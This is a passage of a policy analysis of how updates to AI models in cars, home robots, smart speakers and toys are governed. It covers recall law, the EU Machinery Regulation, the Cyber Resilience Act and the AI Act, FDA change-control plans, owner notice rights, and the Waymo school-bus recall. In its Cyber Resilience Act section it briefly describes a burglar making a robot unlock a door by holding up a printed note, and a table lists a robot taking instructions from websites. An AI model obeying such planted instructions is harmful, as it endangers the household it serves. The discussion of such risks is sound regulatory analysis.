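For a simple software bug, the interruption might last only days, because the factory can install the corrected version in new cars. If the company has to retrain and retest a driving model, the interruption could last months. That gives the company a strong reason to call the update an improvement rather than a recall. China's filing requirement partly offsets this incentive, since it covers improvements too.

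### New behaviour without a defect

Recall law can apply to the way a model drives, even when no part of the car has broken. In February 2023 Tesla recalled cars with FSD Beta because the system could go straight from a turn-only lane, enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely, or respond too little to a change in the speed limit.

But someone first has to conclude that there is a defect, and a company releasing a new model normally believes it is better than the old one. Raviv suggests three questions for deciding whether an update is a recall: Does the update address a safety defect? Does the problem affect safety, or only something like the climate control? Does the update merely improve a car that was already sound? All three are about the old software, so they don't cover whether the new version handles some situations worse.

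Raviv separately advises companies to consider how an update will affect all of a car's functions before releasing it. That is good advice, but following it produces no public record. If an updated driving model made fewer mistakes overall but some new ones, it would probably count as an improvement, and the company would have nothing to file. Tesla presented version 15 of FSD as an improvement in this way.

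If the new mistakes cause crashes, it may take a long time to connect them to the update. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only on crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. The Autosteer recall came 28 months after the Autopilot investigation opened. A company can replace its driving model more than once in that time, so investigators may be studying crashes caused by a version no longer on the road.

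NHTSA already has to investigate a system while its maker is changing it. In March 2026, it expanded an investigation into how Tesla's FSD behaves when its cameras cannot see well (NHTSA, 2026). In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla was already updating the software that detects such conditions, so NHTSA also has to find out which cars have the new version and how well it works.

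NHTSA can demand a history of such changes. In April 2021 it asked Tesla to list every firmware improvement to its city-street steering and the purpose of each. Such a list would be useful to owners and researchers, but Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.

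## Which rules apply when the device is a robot, a speaker or a toy?

Most robots, speakers and toys don't go through type approval, so there is no officially approved design to compare a later update with, as there is for a car. In the EU, the maker usually checks its own product against the legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment, and then puts the CE mark on it. The product needs a new assessment if a later change is large enough to count as a "substantial modification".

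The Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act each define that term differently. Most of their relevant duties do not apply yet. As of December 2026, the only ones makers have to comply with are the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on reporting security problems.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers most machines with powered moving parts, though not cars. It applies from January 20, 2027. Shops can keep selling machines that reached the market under the old rules before then, so even a robot bought after that date may not need to have the records the new regulation requires.

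The regulation also excludes audio equipment and household appliances that already fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. This excludes an Echo speaker and probably a robot vacuum cleaner. A home-help robot is harder to classify because the regulation doesn't define "appliance". The robot does household chores and connects by Wi-Fi, but few people would call a machine that walks around and lifts things an appliance.

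For machines it does cover, the regulation requires several kinds of record:

- The machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and make that information easily accessible at all times.
- It must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.
- Its control system must keep a log of interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after the sale, for five years after the upload.
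- If its behaviour is "self-evolving" and software performs its safety functions, it must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year.

The five-year log is in one respect better than the RXSWIN in cars, which can stay the same when the software changes. But the log exists only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the rules. It also lists versions without storing the software itself, so an investigator could learn that version 4.2 was running when a robot knocked someone over and still have no copy to test.

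The maker must keep its technical documentation for ten years, and an authority can ask for any source code or programming logic in it. That may not help with a neural network, because the regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, and model weights are not written in one.

The record-keeping duties have two further gaps. Many robots have a learned model that chooses movements and a simpler controller that stops the arm when something goes wrong. A maker could argue that only the controller is safety software, which would keep the learned model out of the five-year log. The broader duty to collect evidence of software changes would still apply, but it has no stated retention period. Both duties concern software installed on the machine or uploaded to it, so they don't clearly cover a model on a supplier's server.

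### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's law on the digital security of connected products, covers smart speakers, connected toys and most robots. It does not cover cars, which have their own security rules under type approval. Home voice assistants and internet-connected toys that talk are on the CRA's list of "important" products, which face a stricter assessment.

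Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties start on December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had 24 hours to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. This duty extends to devices already in people's homes. A maker would have to report that a hacker had replaced the model in a fleet of robots, but if the maker itself installed a worse model and the robots began dropping plates, it would not have to report that, because nobody had breached their security.

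Under the CRA, a substantial modification is a change after the sale that affects the product's compliance with the essential security requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker had it assessed (Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance*, an unofficial copy of the law). The European Commission published guidance on this in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, an update can also qualify if it significantly alters the product's security risks. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to follow it.

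A substantially modified product counts as a new one and needs a fresh assessment, though the maker doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. Like a carmaker, the maker of a product with a retrained model has to work out which old test results still hold.

The CRA covers server-side changes better than UN R156. Orrick explains that remote processing counts as part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the maker either designed it or had it designed under the maker's responsibility. Amazon's own Nova models, running on Amazon's servers, would probably count as part of an Echo. Anthropic's Claude is less certain, because Amazon runs the service but did not design the model. Alexa+'s router could therefore send one request to a model that is legally part of the speaker and the next to one that arguably isn't. A toy company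 that rents a standard model from OpenAI, as FoloToy did for its Kumma bear, has an even stronger argument that the model is someone else's service.

Makers must also provide security updates separately from feature updates where this is technically feasible. An owner could then get an urgent repair without also changing how the speaker behaves. This works well when the flaw is in ordinary code, but it may be harder if, for example, a burglar can make a robot unlock the front door by holding up a printed note. The maker might fix this with a separate filter, or it might have to retrain the model to ignore such notes. Retraining can break other things the robot used to do correctly, and the owner could not avoid those changes by installing only the security fix, because both would be in the same file.

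Companies had worried that even routine repairs would count as substantial modifications. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomes the final guidance for reducing that risk. The Coalition represents companies that would bear the cost, but its concern was reasonable, because a maker that expects weeks of paperwork for every patch will patch less often.

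### The AI Act after the 2026 omnibus

The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification fits a model swap best, because it can cover changes in how well the model performs. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI, which include accuracy and robustness, or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after the sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count.

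*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a vendor updating a recruitment tool. The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. CERRE concludes that whether the swap is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update.

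CERRE calls the scope of that assessment a strategic choice for the provider. A robot maker could write that it will "periodically replace the model with an improved version" and later argue that it had planned every swap. If authorities accepted such a sentence, the rule would achieve very little. In June 2026 the Commission was still working on guidelines for substantial modifications, and it would help if the Commission used them to explain how specific a plan has to be.

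These rules apply only to high-risk systems, and few household devices seem likely to qualify. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product must also be assessed by an outside body. Many toy makers can assess their own toys, so a new model in a talking bear would often fall outside the rules, even if it spoke to children inappropriately. Speakers mostly fall outside them too, because an amendment from July 2026 clarifies that an outside assessment required only because of radio interference does not count.

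That amendment is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and by a year, to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

For robots, the more important change is that the omnibus removed machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. That saves work, but how well the new requirements protect people depends on what the Commission writes.

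The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It doesn't have to carry over Article 43, which sets out when a modified system needs a new assessment. The Commission may amend only the Machinery Regulation's annex on safety requirements, so the definition of a substantial modification, which is in the main text, will stay as it is unless the EU's lawmakers change it. The article on quality management could still bring some control over model changes, because it covers procedures for handling modifications.

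Older designs can also be exempt. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. This gives makers a reason to describe a new model as a minor change, or to keep an outdated one.

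### One robot under all three definitions

Suppose a company sells a home robot in 2029, when all these rules apply, that tidies rooms and loads the dishwasher. Its vision-language-action model turns camera images and spoken requests into movements, and a separate conventional controller stops the arm if it meets resistance. A year later the company installs a new model, which finishes more chores in tests but also moves the arm closer to people.

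Assume first that the robot counts as machinery. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The risk calls for new guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

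The new model meets the first condition. It probably meets the third as well, because an arm that passes closer to people is more likely to hit one.

The second condition is awkward when a company updates its own robot, because the company planned the update in the ordinary sense of the word. "Planned" may mean planned when the robot went on sale, but that isn't in the definition, whereas the AI Act refers explicitly to the first assessment. If the definition is taken literally, a manufacturer could hardly ever make a substantial modification to its own machine.

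The fourth condition excludes most of the remaining changes. If the existing controller can still stop the arm in time, the robot needs no new protection, so the change isn't substantial even though the risk has gone up. If the robot did need another sensor to detect people, an over-the-air update could not supply it. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new safety limit in software counts as a protective device.

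The CRA has no exception for planned changes. It also doesn't matter under the CRA how close the arm comes to anyone, as long as the robot's security and purpose stay the same, so the answer for this update is no.

The AI Act's definition no longer applies directly to this robot, since it is a machine. If it did, the new model could well be a substantial modification, unless the first assessment had anticipated it. The answers change with what the new model does:

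| What the new model changes | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act's definition, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm passes closer to people, and the old controller still copes | No | No | Possibly, if unplanned |
| The robot moves so fast that it needs another sensor to detect people | Yes, if unplanned | No | Probably, if unplanned |
| The robot starts minding a small child, which was not one of its tasks | Only if it needs new physical protection | Yes | Yes, if unplanned |
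| The robot takes instructions from websites and other devices | Probably not | Probably | Possibly, if unplanned |

The change in the first row most resembles an ordinary model swap, and it is the least likely to lead to a new assessment. Under the stricter engineering standard in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the company should test the robot again in all four cases.

It also matters which company swaps the model. If a supplier replaces it without telling the robot's manufacturer, the manufacturer has clearly not planned the change, so the second condition is easy to meet. If the swap also meets the other conditions, the supplier legally becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot and has to assess it. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* warns that after several upgrades, different companies can each be responsible for their own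 part of a machine, and that these responsibilities can be hard to separate. Owners who modify their own robots for private use do not become manufacturers.

Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. They take on the manufacturer's duties if they change a product in any way that might affect its compliance. A shop that installed the new model could therefore have to prove more about the product's compliance than the company that trained the model.

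If the robot counts as a household appliance, the Machinery Regulation and its logging requirement do not apply. The robot would still have to meet the safety rules for radio equipment and consumer products, and the AI Act could apply directly, because the exemption covers only machinery. But the AI Act's rules on changes would matter only if the robot was high-risk, which again depends on whether its AI counts as a safety component.

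The omnibus makes that question harder. Under it, AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience or automation is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. A model that lets a robot load the dishwasher is there for convenience, but if it fails, the robot could hit a toddler with a pan. The second rule seems to take priority, since it begins with "notwithstanding". The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly, as a separately sold part with a safety function. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission wants companies to use only the AI Act's definition when classifying a system under that act. The same model could therefore be a safety component under one law and not the other.

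Even so, the robot would probably not be high-risk. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment when machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, but here a conventional controller performs that function. The company could therefore assess the robot itself, and without a compulsory outside assessment the AI is not high-risk. The new AI requirements for machinery cover only high-risk systems, so they would not apply either. Separating the learned model from the safety controller is good engineering, but it also exempts the model that moves the arm from the strictest rules.

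### How American regulators handle changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed scheme for changing a model after approval. It applies to medical devices, so it would not cover a robot that only does housework. Normally a company has to apply to the FDA again when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Alternatively, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again.

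For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might expect to retrain it on images from two more brands of scanner. The plan for that retraining would have three parts.

The first is a description of the modifications, which lists each change the maker intends to make and the effect it expects on performance. It also says whether every hospital will get the same version and whether people or software will carry out the update. An entry such as "Retrain on images from these two scanners to detect more strokes" is specific enough to check, unlike "Improve the model".

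The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers where the new data will come from, how the maker will keep test images separate from training images, and how retraining will work. As in a careful staged release, the maker sets in advance the results the new version must achieve. The protocol also covers how the update will reach hospitals and how the maker will inform users and monitor the results.

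The third part is an impact assessment. The maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The maker also has to consider the changes together, since two updates that are harmless separately can interact. For example, a model retrained to detect more strokes might raise more false alarms, and a second update for a new scanner could make that worse.

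Such a plan doesn't cover every change. Making the program look for tumours too would change its intended use and require a new review. The maker cannot release a retrained version under the plan if it misses the pass mark. If the plan doesn't describe a modification, the ordinary rules apply, and the maker decides whether the modification needs a new application. Changes to the plan itself generally need the FDA's agreement, because otherwise a maker could win approval for a strict plan and loosen it later.

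Replacing the whole model with next year's version from an outside supplier would probably not fit, because the maker could hardly describe a model that doesn't exist yet or explain how its supplier will train it.

The FDA's scheme has an important advantage over the EU's exception for planned changes, because a regulator reads the plan and can reject a vague one. A robot maker that assesses its own product only has to satisfy itself. Regulators could hardly review a plan for every speaker and toy, so the scheme seems more practical for robots strong enough to injure someone.

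A good plan can still miss effects outside the device. CERRE gives a hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a change plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Its estimates now mean something slightly different, so the second system may give worse warnings even though nobody has changed it. The same thing could happen at home if a robot relied on a speaker to identify who was in the room.

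### Britain and the United States

Britain's security rules for consumer connectable products are much narrower than the CRA. They ban easily guessed default passwords and require makers to provide a contact for reporting security flaws and to state how long a product will receive security updates. None of these requirements limits how often a maker can replace a speaker's model.

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's substantial modification rules for home robots. A company can sell a robot without federal approval and later change how it moves without a new assessment. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if the robot is dangerous, and companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. As with NHTSA and cars, both depend on someone first recognising a defect. Household robots have no licence plates and their accidents rarely produce police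 reports, so a gradual rise in minor injuries after an update would be even harder to notice than with cars.

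## What must owners be told, and can they refuse?

Drivers have the clearest rights. UN rules require carmakers to make certain information about an update available before and after installation, and in China the user must also agree first. For speakers, toys and household robots in the EU, owners' rights depend on whether the law treats the AI as a separate service or as part of the device. Few owners anywhere can insist on keeping the old version.

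### What drivers learn about an update

R156, in the text on the legal research site Lexploria, lists what a vehicle user must be able to find out before an over-the-air update:

- its purpose, which can include how critical it is and whether it serves a recall, safety or security
- any changes to the vehicle's functions
- how long installation should take
- any functions that may not work in the meantime
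- any instructions that help the user install it safely

Afterwards, the user must be able to learn whether the update succeeded, what it changed and whether the manual has changed.

The regulation requires only that the user is "able to be informed", so a message several menus deep might be enough. One notice can also cover a group of similar updates, so a driver may not learn which one altered the steering.

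A model swap doesn't fit the second item well. If a carmaker retrains the network that keeps the car in its lane, the function is still lane keeping, and "improved lane keeping" would arguably describe the change. No item on the list requires disclosure of situations that the new version handles worse.

China's 2025 notice on over-the-air updates requires much the same information. According to CMS, it also requires the carmaker to get the user's confirmation before any such update.

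| | UN R156 | China's 2025 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to the car | Yes | Yes |
| Duration and unavailable functions | Yes | Yes |
| User's agreement | Not required | Required |
| Result | Must be available to the user | Carmaker must inform the user |
| How to return to the old version | Not listed | Not listed |

If carmakers follow it, the Chinese rule should prevent updates that owners know nothing about, such as the alleged "battery locking". But an owner's agreement means little if they don't know what the update does. For example, an owner might tap "Install" under a message about battery optimisation without knowing that the update will reduce the car's range.

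It also matters whether owners can choose when an update runs. *¿Estamos locos o qué?* (Fuentes, 2026) describes a driver in a hurry whose car would not start because of an update. For someone about to leave for the airport, the update's expected duration may be the most useful information in the notice.

Neither set of rules is likely to help when a car's voice assistant runs on a server-based model and the company replaces that model, because there is no installation in the car to announce or confirm.

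### The app and the teddy bear

The EU has a fairly good rule on changing digital products, but it leaves out most devices. It is Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive. The article applies when a company supplies digital content or a digital service over a period of time and changes it more than is necessary to keep it in line with the contract. The company may do this only if:

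1. the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
2. the consumer pays nothing extra
3. the company informs the consumer clearly

If the change makes the service worse for the consumer in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice must describe the change, give its date and explain the consumer's right to end the contract. The consumer can do so free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

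Suppose a parent pays monthly for a storytelling app, and the company replaces its model with one that no longer understands the child's regional accent. The problem is more than minor for this family, so the parent could cancel under Article 19. The company could avoid cancellations by keeping the old model available, so the article gives companies a reason to do this but does not require it. The European Union fully harmonised its rules on such changes, so a member country cannot simply give customers longer to cancel.

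If the same model speaks through a teddy bear, the bear falls under the European Union's Sale of Goods Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019). The directive covers "goods with digital elements", meaning physical products that contain or connect to digital content or services and could not perform their functions without them. A talking bear that cannot talk without its server fits that definition, and so does a smart speaker.

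It isn't always obvious which of the two directives applies. According to a Council of the European Union paper (2018), written while the EU was negotiating the law, that depends on what the sales contract includes, with a presumption for cases of doubt. A subscription that the parent buys separately for the bear could therefore still come under the Digital Content Directive.

The Sale of Goods Directive has no counterpart to Article 19. It makes the seller responsible for updates that keep the product in line with the contract, which the Council paper lists among the law's major innovations. But if the maker changes the bear for its own reasons, the directive doesn't require a valid reason or advance notice, and it doesn't give the parent a 30-day right to end the contract. A family therefore has more rights with the app than with the bear, even though both use the same model.

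The bear's owner does have the legal guarantee, which lasts at least two years, and could argue that the toy no longer does what the contract promised or what a buyer could reasonably expect. That argument would be easy to make if the bear stopped talking, but much harder if it misunderstood one sentence in ten.

The claim would also be against the shop, which had no part in the swap and cannot supply a better model. Romero (2026), in *Tu coche puede perder funciones*, warns that car dealers face the same problem, since they may have to refund customers whose cars lose functions through software. That seems unfair to dealers, though it might be useful if they pass the cost on to the makers.

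Copying Article 19 into the Sale of Goods Directive would not be enough. Someone who cancels a storytelling app can choose another, but cancelling a speaker's assistant leaves the owner with a speaker that does very little. A right to cancel would have to come with either the old version or some money back.

### A new ban on hiding bad news

Since September 27, 2026, European Union countries have had to apply *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024). Under it, companies may not withhold from consumers the fact that a software update will make a product or digital service work worse. The ban covers all updates, including security updates. Companies also may not present an update as necessary if it only improves features.

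The directive's preamble gives the example of an update that drains a smartphone's battery or slows the phone. Apple once used an update to slow iPhones with worn batteries, did not make this clear to owners, and later paid to settle claims in the United States.

The ban applies less clearly to a new model that is better on average. If a speaker's new model gets more requests right overall but fails at some that used to work, the maker could argue that the update improves the product. The preamble supports a stricter reading, because it refers to harm to "any of the features" of the phone. On that reading, the maker would have to mention the losses, at least if they affected a recognisable feature such as playing music.

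A maker could try to avoid the duty by never comparing the two versions. The preamble makes this harder, since under it companies that develop updates are generally expected to know about their negative effects. Shops may rely on the developer's information if it is reliable. But the ban can't do much about a fault that nobody has found, as with Volvo's brakes.

The ban may cover server-side changes better than the vehicle rules do. The directive defines a software update to include "a functionality update", and the definition does not mention downloading or installing, so a new model on a server could count as one.

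The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on November 11, 2026, would turn the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices into a regulation, which would apply directly in every member country. It would keep the existing list of banned practices, presumably including the one on updates.

The proposal would affect updates mainly by strengthening enforcement. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could itself investigate the most widespread infringements and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The proposal would also ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Depending on how regulators interpret it, that ban might restrict an app that keeps pressing its user to accept an upgrade.

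The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force. Nobody can rely on them before the end of 2027, and probably not until later.

### What a lost function is worth

In a dispute over Hongqi, a brand of the Chinese carmaker FAW, owners were told exactly what they would lose. Danish owners had waited months for a fix for faults that, among other things, made their electric cars brake for no visible reason. According to Schacht (2026), in *Nyt bilmærke nedgraderer kundernes biler*, they instead got a letter in October 2026 from the importer, Wismo, offering the 253 owners 50,000 Danish kroner (about €6,700) if they accepted a permanent downgrade of eight assistance functions.

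FAW planned to fix the braking problem with a software update but dropped the plan, Bjørkelo (2026) reports in *Deaktiverer adaptiv cruise*. Six functions would disappear and two would change. Auto Świat's *Te chińskie auta hamują bez powodu. Producent nie umie ich naprawić* reports that FAW admitted it could not effectively fix the braking.

Norwegian owners then received an offer of about 70,000 Norwegian kroner. Williksen (2026), in *Svein nekter å ha bilen lenger*, puts the number of cars sold there at 368 and lists what owners who accept will lose:

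- adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead
- emergency lane keeping
- assisted lane changes
- automatic parking
- automatic emergency braking in reverse
- an assistant for emergency manoeuvres

The cars would keep ordinary cruise control, and the system that helps drivers observe speed limits would only give warnings.

This notice is much better than a promise of a "more delightful" assistant, because owners can see what they will lose and decide what it is worth. One owner, Svein Jakobsen, decided it was worth more than the offer, which was about a tenth of the 671,000 kroner he had paid for his car in spring 2025. He told Williksen that sudden hard braking had caused two very serious near-accidents and that nobody else in his family would drive the car. He has hired a lawyer to cancel the purchase, which the importer has not offered to do. The seller may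 use against him the fact that he noticed software problems on the test drive.

It isn't clear what happens to owners who refuse. Schacht and Williksen describe an offer that owners can accept, while Bjørkelo writes only that the maker is switching the functions off. If refusing means that the functions stay on, the car may go on braking hard with traffic behind it. It would be safer to switch them off at once and settle the money afterwards, because tying the two together gives owners a reason to keep a dangerous function while they bargain.

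Tesla paid American owners far less, $625 each, to settle claims over its 2019 battery limits. But it later restored the voltage in most of the affected cars, while the Hongqi downgrade is permanent.

In both cases owners could point to a definite loss, such as 25 miles of range or a parking assistant. That would be much harder if the maker replaced the driving model. The car might judge gaps in traffic a little worse than before without losing any function, and to show this the owner would need test results that only the maker has.

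### Do owners read release notes?

There seems to be little direct research on whether people read or understand the update notes for their cars and speakers, so the available evidence comes from particular incidents. Many Echo owners felt that the change to Alexa+ had come without warning, although Amazon had displayed a notice. About 1,000 American Volvos still lacked the brake repair a month after the recall began, but this is weak evidence about reading, because some owners may have read the letter and been unable to install the update. Still, few notices can give a stronger reason to act than a risk of losing the brakes, and an announcement of "general improvements" will presumably get less attention.

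Poor notes may be part of the reason. Tesla's promise of "more natural" speed control in school zones, for example, leaves even a careful reader guessing. A usable note could look like this (the details are invented):

> From December 12, your car will start slowing down 50 metres before a marked school zone instead of at the sign. In our tests, the new version was slower to detect temporary school signs, so you will need to watch for those yourself. You can go back to the previous version until January 11 under Settings > Software.

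The notice takes perhaps 15 seconds to read. The sentence about temporary signs is the most valuable, because it tells the driver where to pay more attention. A company would also be least willing to write that sentence, since a lawyer could quote it after a crash. The company can write it only if it has compared the two versions situation by situation.

A note to owners can't list every small change in a model's behaviour. It makes more sense to tell them only about changes that should alter what they do, and to publish the fuller test results for researchers and safety groups.

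A smart speaker could announce the change aloud the first few times someone uses it, so no written note would be needed. The announcement would also reach people in the household who never see the owner's email.

### Refusal and security

The main argument against letting owners refuse updates is that many would refuse ones they need for security or safety. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade group for technology companies, pointed out during negotiations on the EU's new consumer rules that uninstalled updates are a major reason many consumer devices are insecure. It added that some updates protect people physically, for example by keeping batteries from overheating. It therefore asked lawmakers not to discourage security updates.

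The group is right about security, even though it represents companies that would rather not write unflattering notices. Refusing a security update can also harm other people, because criminals can use a hacked speaker to attack someone else's network.

The argument is much weaker for an update that only changes an assistant's manner or abilities. If a household keeps the old voice assistant, nobody else is worse off. But makers often put both kinds of change in one package, and the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on separating them does not apply until December 2027.

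A car's driving model falls somewhere in between. If the new version is better at spotting pedestrians, a driver who keeps the old one because it feels smoother puts other people at risk without their consent. But the new version may also be worse on a road the driver uses every day. With driver assistance, the driver can at least switch the system off and steer.

It therefore seems reasonable to let owners postpone a safety or security fix for a few days but not refuse it, and to let them refuse other changes. If a fix removes something they paid for, they should be able to install it and still claim compensation.

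Keeping old versions available also costs money, and more with every release, because the maker has to keep testing and securing each one. A toy company that rents its model may have no old version to offer once the supplier retires it. A right to go back within 30 days, the same period as in Article 19, would cost less. That is long enough to notice that a speaker no longer understands a child, but not to discover a fault that appears once in several years of driving. Google gives owners considerably longer, letting them return from Gemini to the old Assistant until August 2027.

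### When the user is not the buyer

Most of these rights belong to whoever bought the device or pays for the service. R156 is wider because it refers to the vehicle's user, which includes someone who rents a car. But the car may have shown its update message to the previous customer, and someone who rented the same model last month will expect it to behave as it did then. A rental company could add a line about the update to the handover sheet.

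The Chinese requirement for confirmation is awkward for shared cars. If the driver confirms, a weekend renter can approve a change that the owner then has to live with, and if a fleet manager confirms, the drivers may never hear about it.

Employees have less protection than consumers under EU consumer law. The Digital Content Directive covers contracts between traders and consumers, so a warehouse that subscribes to a robot service gets no rights under Article 19. The people who work beside the robots have no contract with the maker, so they depend on their employer to find out about a change and tell them. The employer may not know either if the supplier has swapped the model on its own servers.

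Second-hand buyers may get a device that has already been changed. An owner could accept the Hongqi compensation and then sell the car to someone who has read in the original brochure that it has adaptive cruise control. A buyer who got the car from a dealer could complain there, but the Sale of Goods Directive doesn't apply to sales between private people. An adviser quoted by Schacht fears that the cars could become impossible to sell.

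Digital service records can leave out what a used-car buyer needs to know. Romero (2026), in *Mercedes se enfrenta a críticas por un historial digital incompleto*, describes a buyer who discovered that the digital history of a Mercedes had left out a serious fault. A used-car buyer would also need the history to list every update that added, removed or noticeably changed a function. Carmakers that follow R156 already record which functions each update may affect, but they keep those records for the authorities, and R156 doesn't require them to show the records to the next owner.

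## How can bystanders find out?

A company can tell a car's owner about an update through an app, a screen or a letter, but it has no contact details for the pedestrians who will cross in front of that car. They can't consent to the update or refuse it, and they can hardly avoid every street the car uses. They mostly learn of a change by noticing that the car behaves differently, or by hearing from someone else who noticed.

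### Waymo's cars become more assertive

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was long known for very cautious driving, but by autumn 2025 people in San Francisco were noticing a difference. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a driver who saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do that. A pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, had just passed the front of a Waymo at a crosswalk when it started to accelerate. He was startled and guessed that Waymo had made the programming more aggressive.

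Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, confirmed the change to Bindley, saying the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". The cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick argued that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

This is a reasonable aim, and some people benefit from it. One regular passenger used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck, and now takes them without hesitation. But pedestrians who had learned that a Waymo always waits had to unlearn it, and nobody had told them the cars had changed. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but Schreiber can't tell from that average whether the next car will wait until he reaches the kerb. Bindley's examples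 are anecdotes and don't show whether the new driving style put pedestrians at more risk.

Research suggests that an unannounced change to a self-driving car could endanger pedestrians. In the Stanford experiment *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty. People crossed in front of it without much trouble, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), a theoretical paper by Millard-Ball, argues that people who know a car will always yield can step out in front of it with impunity. If pedestrians do learn this, they are most at risk just after an update makes the cars less likely to yield. No published study seems to have followed pedestrians through such an update.

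### The school buses

Waymo did not intend the change that caused the most trouble. In Texas, as elsewhere in the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

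This looks like a negative flip, since Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release. Waymo doesn't say whether it had retrained a model, but predicting what other road users will do is a typical task for one. So this is probably the best-documented example so far of a change to a driving model that made a car worse at something important.

The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
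| September 22, 2025 | First known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its next regular release |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| December 1 | Austin's school district records its 20th violation |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12, 2026 | Another Waymo passes a school bus in Austin |
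| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into whether the fix worked |

Outsiders exposed Waymo's failure to stop for school buses. An Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus in September (Michigan Public, 2025). *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened NHTSA's investigation, cites media reports as the reason for it. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations (Education Week, 2026). The school district could therefore count them, while a pedestrian who saw one car pass one bus could have taken it for a fluke.

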